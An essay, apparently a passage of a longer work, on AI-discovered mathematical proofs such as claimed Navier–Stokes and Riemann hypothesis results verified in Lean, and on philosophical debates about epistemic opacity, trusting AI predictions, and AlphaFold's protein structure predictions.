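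OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine of them wrote a companion paper that verified, shortened and commented on the argument. It was released with the announcement, so other mathematicians had a human explanation from the first day. Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture* quotes one of the nine, Thomas Bloom, who wrote that the AI's proof was "completely valid" but that people had significantly improved it.

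The proof also used existing tools, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, thought AIs had an advantage because they could explore for longer and in riskier directions without getting overwhelmed.

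People probably understood the result more quickly because it was a counterexample. Refuting Erdős meant describing some arrangements and counting their pairs, whereas a proof that he was right would have had to cover every possible arrangement. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said that such a proof would have been far richer, because it would probably have required new insights. How quickly people understood this result is therefore only weak evidence of how well they will understand others. But the result does show that an AI can find something that mathematicians had failed to find for 80 years and that people can then understand.

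### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

OpenAI's next major result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, was much harder to understand. These equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so if the equations allow it, they must stop describing the fluid correctly at that point. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including this one, accepts either answer. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a proof that the speed can become infinite may include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid.

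On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a breakdown of this kind. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti while it speeds up. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Around 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

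People contributed more than this description suggests. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When the agents solved a related question about frictionless fluids, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. The researchers also used software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

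The approach came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined an endless sequence of well-behaved solutions, which they think of as layers, into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the frictionless equations, but adding up the layers made the outside force too rough to meet the prize rules, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

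Two weeks after the announcement, few people claimed to have learned much from the 166-page paper. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist and number theorist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

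The paper and the Lean code then turned out not to match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a study from 6 October by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge. Hansen thinks that the code solves the problem, but that the paper gives a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. A formal proof guarantees only its own statement, not any accompanying text, so if there were two proofs, anyone who struggled through the paper was reading one that Lean had never checked.

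The mathematics is probably harder than in the unit-distance proof, but OpenAI also announced this result in September, three days after the agents found the proof, whereas in May it had waited until outside mathematicians had written an explanation. Some of the difficulty in understanding the proof therefore comes from how the company published it, and is not evidence of a limit on human minds.

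The pace of new results has made this worse. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which Torres counts as 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. If each result needed nine mathematicians to explain it, as the one in May did, the October release would need 3,393. Three weeks later the company announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. One is a 1,147-page proof that an important theory in physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, so mathematicians outside the committee can't check it or try to understand it.

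### Seventeen million lines

The best example so far of a proof that has been checked but not understood is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal 0) determine how far the number of primes differs from the usual estimate. Some zeros are the negative even numbers. Riemann guessed that all the others are complex numbers with real part ½, which would make the difference as small as possible. Mathematicians have long assumed that he was right, and many published theorems depend on the hypothesis.

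Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Reading the Lean code at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would take almost 24 years. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Anthropic's model Claude then supplied some of the most important steps. He admitted he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

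The organizations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the new proof established that statement and not an easier one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

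Very few theorems have been checked as thoroughly as the Riemann hypothesis, yet nobody claims to understand its proof in full. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's view that no human yet does. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft guide explaining the methods. In the Quanta report that Torres summarizes, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

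A second claimed proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, which mathematicians knew was right but could not follow. Alessandro Masullo had written the second proof, a 940-page draft, for human readers without using AI. Within hours, according to Torres, readers reported problems in it that they had found with AI models. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. They could follow Masullo's reasoning but did not know whether it was right.

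### What a certified proof leaves out

For most of history, mathematicians convinced one another that a theorem was true by explaining why. Thurston thought the explanation was the more important part. He wrote, in a passage that opens Avigad's essay, that mathematicians succeed to the extent that their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* similarly describes proofs as valuable for both the certainty and the understanding they give. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems and proofs a "residue" of mathematical work whose real product is human understanding.

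Avigad reports a proposal by Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris that understanding a proof requires seeing it as carrying out a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it. By this standard, Alpöge partly understands the proof, because he knows the overall approach and why he chose it but not how all the pieces work. Someone who only ran the Lean checker does not understand it at all.

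Avigad also thinks we can describe the abilities that make up understanding without specifying whether they belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. On his view, Claude may therefore understand the proof better than anyone else does. It is also possible that Claude does not understand it either, and found the steps by trying a great many and keeping those that passed the check. We cannot tell which from the Lean code, because it records only the steps that worked.

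Mathematicians disagree about whether it is acceptable to publish a proof that nobody understands. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release one that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that the aim is to understand, not to win a race, but he defended Alpöge. He drew on an image from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who in February 2026 imagined a library that already contains every proof, where mathematicians would still have to work to understand them. Calegari wrote that Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way, and that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

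Litt's library helps separate finding a proof from understanding it, and suggests why the first proof an AI finds may be so hard to read. The library would hold many correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, some clear and some dreadful. A checker rejects the wrong ones but doesn't identify the clear ones. Alpöge says that his own code "is full of garbage", and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route.

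Terence Tao, another winner of the Fields Medal, worries that mathematicians may have less reason to do that work. In March he told Patel that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he gave the hypothetical example of a solution to Navier–Stokes, produced mostly by AI, that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances" (extract reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). Researchers would no longer develop the ideas they would have needed to solve the problem themselves.

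In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one mathematician compared AI to a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym. The comparison fits students, who solve exercises only to learn from them. It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because people also wanted to know whether it was true. Mathematicians can still study a proof that nobody has read. A number theorist can now change an assumption in one part of the Lean code, rerun the checker and see which later steps fail. This would tell her which parts of the argument matter without her having to read all 17 million lines.

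Tao's worry seems more serious as a worry about motivation. Mathematicians get more credit for solving a famous problem than for explaining somebody else's solution, and even fewer people may want to explain a machine's. Before giving his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) that mathematicians should be more explicitly aware of their broader goals, "not just the ones that can be efficiently resolved by computers". Rewarding explanation more might prevent some of the harm he fears.

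### Whether any proof resists understanding in principle

None of these proofs is known to be beyond human understanding. People have not had time to digest most of them. The Riemann proof was only weeks old when Maynard said that nobody fully understood it. Mathematicians have always needed time to work out what was essential in an important proof, even when a person wrote it. Avigad and Morris traced how the proof of a theorem about primes changed from Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's original in 1837 to a version from 1927. Richard Dedekind published four versions of one of his own proofs. Avigad compares this reworking to how software engineers reorganize a program that already works.

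The way Lean builds definitions also gives a general reason to doubt that a proof in it could contain an alien concept. Every definition builds on earlier ones, and the earliest are ideas that people chose and understand. If Claude used an alien concept in its proof, a mathematician could look up the definition and trace it back to familiar ones. In the terms used for the tesseract, she would have representational access to it. A machine may form concepts that it cannot define in this way, but a proof that Lean accepts could not contain them.

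Even so, she might not understand the concept. Its definition might run to 10,000 lines, and she might follow each one without seeing what the concept was for, like the child who knows the rules of chess but cannot follow a checkmate in four moves. Even a short definition may baffle someone who doesn't know its purpose. So formal verification makes it likely that people could at least represent a machine's proof, but leaves open whether they could grasp why the theorem is true.

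The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to whether people could understand it. The blog Computational Complexity mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If it were 100 for the Riemann proof, a human version would have 170,000 lines, or about 4,000 pages. That would be far too long for most people to read, but mathematicians have coped with proofs of thousands of pages by dividing them among specialists. And if Alpöge is right that most of his code is unnecessary, the argument could be much shorter.

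The proof about Pythagorean triples is a better candidate for one that people will never understand, because ten years later it still consists of a vast number of cases. But this would not be a limit of human minds if there is nothing more to understand. The four-colour theorem is harder to classify. Half a century of work has made its proof shorter and more certain, and mathematicians understand why checking a few hundred arrangements is enough. They do not know whether there is a deeper reason why all of those arrangements pass the check. A machine could settle the question by finding a reason that people could follow.

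Avigad's account suggests how to look for a proof that a machine understands and people cannot. If understanding consists of abilities, someone who understands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be able to adapt it to related problems. Researchers could give such problems to the machine that found the proof and to mathematicians who had studied it for years. They would have to choose problems that nobody had solved, and limit the machine's computing power so that it couldn't succeed by trying everything. If the machine kept solving them and the mathematicians never could, even with access to its proofs and best explanations, that would be some evidence of an understanding that people could not share. Sawin improved on the machine's unit-distance result soon after it appeared, which suggests that people can understand that proof.

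## Scientific results accepted on a machine's authority

Scientists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for most of their work. They can compare a neural network's predictions with experiments, but a hundred correct predictions do not prove that the next one will be correct. If nobody can explain why a network predicts a late frost, farmers and meteorologists can judge the prediction only by the network's past accuracy. Philosophers had already asked, about computer simulations, whether people who rely on such a result know that it is true.

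### Epistemic opacity

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys compared computational methods with scientific instruments. A computer extends what people can work out from a theory, much as a telescope extends what they can see. He concluded that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard for what counts as correct. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he distinguished two kinds of opacity.

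1. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe its result.
2. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

A colleague's spreadsheet is opaque until someone reads its formulas. Humphreys thinks most large simulations remain opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

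Humphreys bases essential opacity on what people can do in practice, although the term suggests a fixed limit on human understanding. A large simulation is out of reach in the same way as the billion-step proof. This would not trouble him, because he thinks philosophers rely too much on what is possible in principle. For example, a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, even if it could be run in principle.

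Opacity is also a property of a process, not of its result. Humphreys accepts that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found functions that solved its equations exactly. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of it does not come from people's limitations. So the opacity of a process is weak evidence that its result is beyond human comprehension.

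Humphreys' larger claim is that computers push people away from the centre of science. Philosophers had always treated science as something that people do and knowledge as something that people have. He asks how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, now that there are "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a study of opaque models in astrophysics, separates the question of whether to trust an opaque model from the question of whether one can learn from it why things happen.

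### When a good record is enough

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. Someone who reads a thermometer knows the temperature without knowing why mercury expands. *Experience generalized* points out that many instruments far outperform the human senses, or work where the senses could not. People rely on testimony in much the same way, as when a traveller asks a station clerk about a train. For a reliabilist, a farmer can know that frost is coming because a network with an excellent record predicts it.

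A machine's past accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions only in similar conditions. The writer David Weinberger describes a program that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which matched the records, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care and most survived. A doctor who sent them home because of this rating would have removed the care that made it accurate.

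Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities because they are much better placed than their users to get certain things right. He considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with such a system's verdict. If a program is right about 95 patients in 100 and a doctor is right about 80, she does worse by following her own judgement whenever they disagree. But suppose three of the program's five mistakes concern the only three patients with asthma. If she knows about the intensive care, she can overrule the program for those three and be right about 98.

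Lange therefore thinks that users should defer to the system by default, unless the question falls outside the area in which people have tested it, it makes systematic errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the users have reasons that the system probably did not consider.

The philosophers Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy does not amount to genuine expertise, and that AI has at most a weak kind of authority. This may be right, but it is a weak objection to the first answer, because people learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no expertise either.

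### From a sequence to a shape

Biologists now routinely rely on AlphaFold 2, a neural network that nobody can follow in detail, to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold 2, showed that the program's predictions were often about as accurate as experimental results.

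The program takes in the amino acid sequence as a string of letters, searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes as well. Positions that tend to change together are therefore often neighbours, even if they are far apart along the chain, and biologists had already used this clue.

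A part of the network called the Evoformer compares the related sequences and estimates how pairs of positions relate to each other. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, credits it with much of the improvement over the first AlphaFold. Another part turns the Evoformer's estimates into coordinates for the protein's atoms. The program also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it placed that amino acid. The program learned to do all this from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had found by experiment.

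The main test of accuracy is a competition called CASP, which takes place every two years. Its organizers collect structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, and give the competing teams only the sequences. They then lay each prediction over the real structure and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct place. The usual score is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 98, the prediction scores 87. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and 87 on the hardest proteins.

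For a reliabilist, this test was close to ideal, because other people held the answers and the program could not have seen them. But AlphaFold's performance varies. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins, only about 58 per cent of the amino acids scored above 70, the usual threshold for a confident prediction. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold 2 tends to be less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and it usually returns only one. A single mutation can disable a protein, yet the program often predicts nearly the same shape with the mutation as without it. A doctor who used it to learn what a patient's rare mutation does would be relying on it for a task outside those that earned its reputation. Even confident predictions are sometimes wrong, so researchers who need exact details, as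 in drug design, still check them by experiment.

### How the model works and why the protein folds

Biologists know a good deal about why proteins fold. Oily amino acids tend to pack together inside, away from water, and opposite charges attract. In the mid-twentieth century, Christian Anfinsen found that an enzyme he had unfolded could refold by itself, so its sequence must contain the information that determines its shape. Given a finished structure, biologists can often explain which contacts hold it together. But they usually cannot work out a new protein's shape from these principles, because its shape depends on thousands of weak forces that nearly cancel out.

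AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the chain folds into it. Researchers have learned about those steps in other ways, including by calculating the forces between atoms to simulate how some small proteins fold.

So people may not know how the network gets from a sequence to a shape, or why the protein folds into that shape. Learning the first would not necessarily explain the second. If researchers decoded AlphaFold completely, they might find that it relied mostly on which positions change together. Positions change together because they touch in the folded protein, so the pattern is evidence of the shape and not one of the forces that produce it.

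Oh and Jin (2026) make this point in general terms in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. One can test whether a model is reliable by comparing its outputs with the real relation between sequences and shapes, and whether an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing it with the model. But neither test establishes that the model works in the same way as the real relation, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the protein, but only outside evidence, such as a theory or an experiment, can make that hypothesis worth taking seriously.

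The reverse also happens, where people understand a model completely and still cannot explain why it works. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off, in billionths of a metre:

wavelength = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n to 3 gives 656.2, the wavelength in nanometres of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and 4, 5 and 6 give the next three lines. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knew why hydrogen's spectrum fit the formula until Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913.

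### Whether a prediction counts as scientific knowledge

Physicists in 1900 surely knew the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, and could have used Balmer's formula to predict the wavelength of a line they had not measured, though they could not explain why the formula worked. This is a problem for the view that a prediction without an explanation is not knowledge. The more plausible form of the second answer is that such predictions are knowledge, but not the kind that science aims at.

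Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that science aims at understanding, which requires that people can explain results, challenge them and keep the skills to do both. They imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use it, but that a world that relied on it would lose the understanding science exists to provide. Nobody there could explain why their vaccines worked, or continue doing science if the oracle disappeared.

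They therefore distinguish "verified" findings, whose correctness scientists have checked by accepted methods, from "understood" ones, which scientists can also explain, defend and contest. They propose that researchers state in their papers whether anyone can explain an AI's result, and note when an argument depends on an unexplained one. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) similarly distinguishes science as a tool for solving problems from science as an intelligible account of why the world is as it is.

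Neither Heidari nor Mohseni wants to forbid the use of unexplained results. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium this way. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, adds the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken. Clinical trials can show that a drug works and is reasonably safe even if its mechanism is unclear.

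An explanation is useful partly because it helps people see where a prediction will stop working, as Bohr's model of hydrogen did. Astronomers had attributed certain lines in starlight to hydrogen, but the model implied that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. Balmer's formula did not show this. Similarly, people who knew why a network's frost forecasts were accurate could better judge whether they would remain accurate in a warmer climate.

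### Whether the knowledge is in the machine

Weinberger takes a more radical view in *Alien knowledge* (2017), writing that people increasingly rely on conclusions from models that machines have created themselves.

1. Knowledge includes a justification for what one believes.
2. For some predictions, the justification is a model inside a machine, which no human mind can comprehend.
3. So this knowledge is not something that human minds contain.

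He calls this kind of justification alien, but not necessarily wrong. Machines may even be closer to the truth than people, who have always had to simplify the world to think about it. According to this third answer, people use knowledge that only the machine has.

Step 2 is the weak point because it does not distinguish what makes a machine's answer right from what gives a person good reason to believe it. A biologist trusts a predicted structure because of AlphaFold's results at CASP, the confidence scores and the experiments that have confirmed similar predictions, not because of the network's weights. She can understand all of this evidence, and if it is good enough, she knows the shape herself, just as the traveller knows when the train is due.

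It is also unclear whether a machine like AlphaFold knows anything. An encyclopedia contains the boiling point of mercury without knowing it. Weinberger seems to have had similar doubts. DBTA's *David Weinberger Considers Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2021) reports a talk in which he asked what it means to get knowledge from a system that has none in it. In 2017 he compared machines to the pebbles that a shepherd who cannot count uses to keep track of his sheep. This suggests that the knowledge belongs to the person and the tool together, which is less startling than a machine having knowledge of its own.

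A project at the University of Alcalá uses the term "safe alienness" for results that people can trust but not fully comprehend, and gives the latest version of AlphaFold as an example. It suggests that some discoveries may always be beyond human comprehension. AlphaFold is a poor example of this, because a biologist can rotate a predicted structure on her screen and see which parts touch. The limits argument does not apply to a result that the machine has already relayed.

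### Asking an expert for reasons

Heidari and Mohseni defend demanding more of a machine than of a doctor, whose diagnosis patients accept without following her reasoning. When people rely on an expert, they argue, somebody in the community still understands the reasoning, and others can question her. Lange adds that people can usually reconstruct some of an expert's reasoning, and that machines do not show hesitation or self-doubt when they are likely to be wrong. AlphaFold is a partial exception, because it gives confidence scores with its predictions. A biologist can tell from a score of 45 that a prediction may be wrong, but not why.

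Experts' reasoning is not transparent either. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us, even though we can observe their inputs and outputs. A radiologist may spot a tumour at a glance and think of her reasons afterwards. Even if those reasons did not lead her to the diagnosis, they are useful because a second radiologist can compare them with the scan.

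People can sometimes also find reasons of this kind for a machine's result. A biologist can check a predicted structure for atoms that are too close together, or for a charged amino acid buried where nothing balances its charge. If she finds no such fault, she has some evidence for the structure that does not depend on AlphaFold's record. Nobody can check a bare forecast of frost a month ahead in this way, because it gives only a date.

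Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* argues that existing accounts of how scientists depend on instruments do not easily fit AI that is essentially opaque. A chemist may not know how her spectrometer works, but an engineer does, and can help if it gives odd readings. AlphaFold's engineers can explain its design and training, but not why it placed a particular atom where it did. So an opaque network can be as good a source of facts as a human expert, but it is less useful for finding out what went wrong.

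### When machines do more of the research

People chose the problem that AlphaFold works on, the data it learned from and the measure of its success. Humphreys called this mixture of human and machine work the "hybrid scenario", and distinguished it from an "automated scenario" in which machines do all the science. Research in 2026 has moved some way towards the automated scenario. Jedlička describes groups of AI agents that divide up a research project, so that a scientist may do little more than set the goal, prompt the system and supervise it.

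CASP is convincing because its organizers hold answers that the competitors have not seen. Reliability is harder to establish when one system proposes a hypothesis, designs the experiment and analyses the results, because a single mistaken assumption could affect every stage and still leave the results looking consistent. Jeannot warns that errors may compound in closed loops like this. Heidari and Mohseni want checks that do not depend entirely on the systems being checked, and think that for now this requires people who understand the subject.

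Carter worries that AI systems will express their findings in concepts that do not match ours, and that these findings will be lost in more output than anyone can read. He writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". His own example of metformin suggests that people can use a discovery while understanding less of it than this implies. To prescribe a new drug, a doctor has to know what it treats, the right dose and the side effects, but not how it works.

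Jeannot's concern is harder to answer because it is about theories. He thinks AI could produce theories that predict experiments extremely well but that people cannot argue about or extend. He compares this to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's moves, but he does not name an existing scientific theory of this kind. AlphaFold is not an example, because it predicts the shapes of proteins without providing a theory of how they fold.

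### A hidden explanation or none

An unexplained model might contain an explanation that nobody has extracted, or it might have learned a regularity that has no short explanation. Weinberger leans towards the second. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021), he regards the world as full of "extreme specificity", so that it might be predictable without being understandable. He calls the inexplicability of machine learning "not a drawback but a truth". The counting argument about compression cannot show whether a particular science's data have a short description. Boge treats what an AI has learned as a separate dimension of its opacity.

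Researchers have begun to investigate this for proteins, with mixed results. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures for proteins but withheld the related sequences it normally uses. Its confidence scores were good at picking out the accurate candidates. They took this as evidence that it had learned to approximate the energy of different shapes, which determines how stable each one is. If they are right, AlphaFold 2 has learned some real physics that somebody could perhaps extract.

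In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. They changed the amino acids around a protein's pocket so that it should no longer hold the small molecule that normally binds there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed the molecule in the pocket, as if relying on examples from their training data. The two results are compatible, because a network could have learned some physics and also memorized many examples.

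Both experiments tested a network in cases where learning a mechanism and copying a pattern should lead to different predictions. Meteorologists could do the same with the frost network by testing it on a continent that was not in its training data. If it still forecast well, it would probably have learned something general about the weather, and they would have good reason to look for it. If it failed, it might have learned thousands of local coincidences.

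Researchers could also try to replace the network with a shorter formula. Suppose a formula with five variables reproduced 80 per cent of the network's successes, one with 50 variables reproduced 90 per cent, and each further gain required many more. The five-variable formula would be a good place to look for an explanation. The remaining successes might have no short explanation for any mind to find.

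The forces that fold a protein are familiar and the general principles fit on a page, but a particular protein's exact shape depends on the combined effect of thousands of small attractions and repulsions. A complete account of how it folds might be extremely long, yet use only concepts a biology student could learn.
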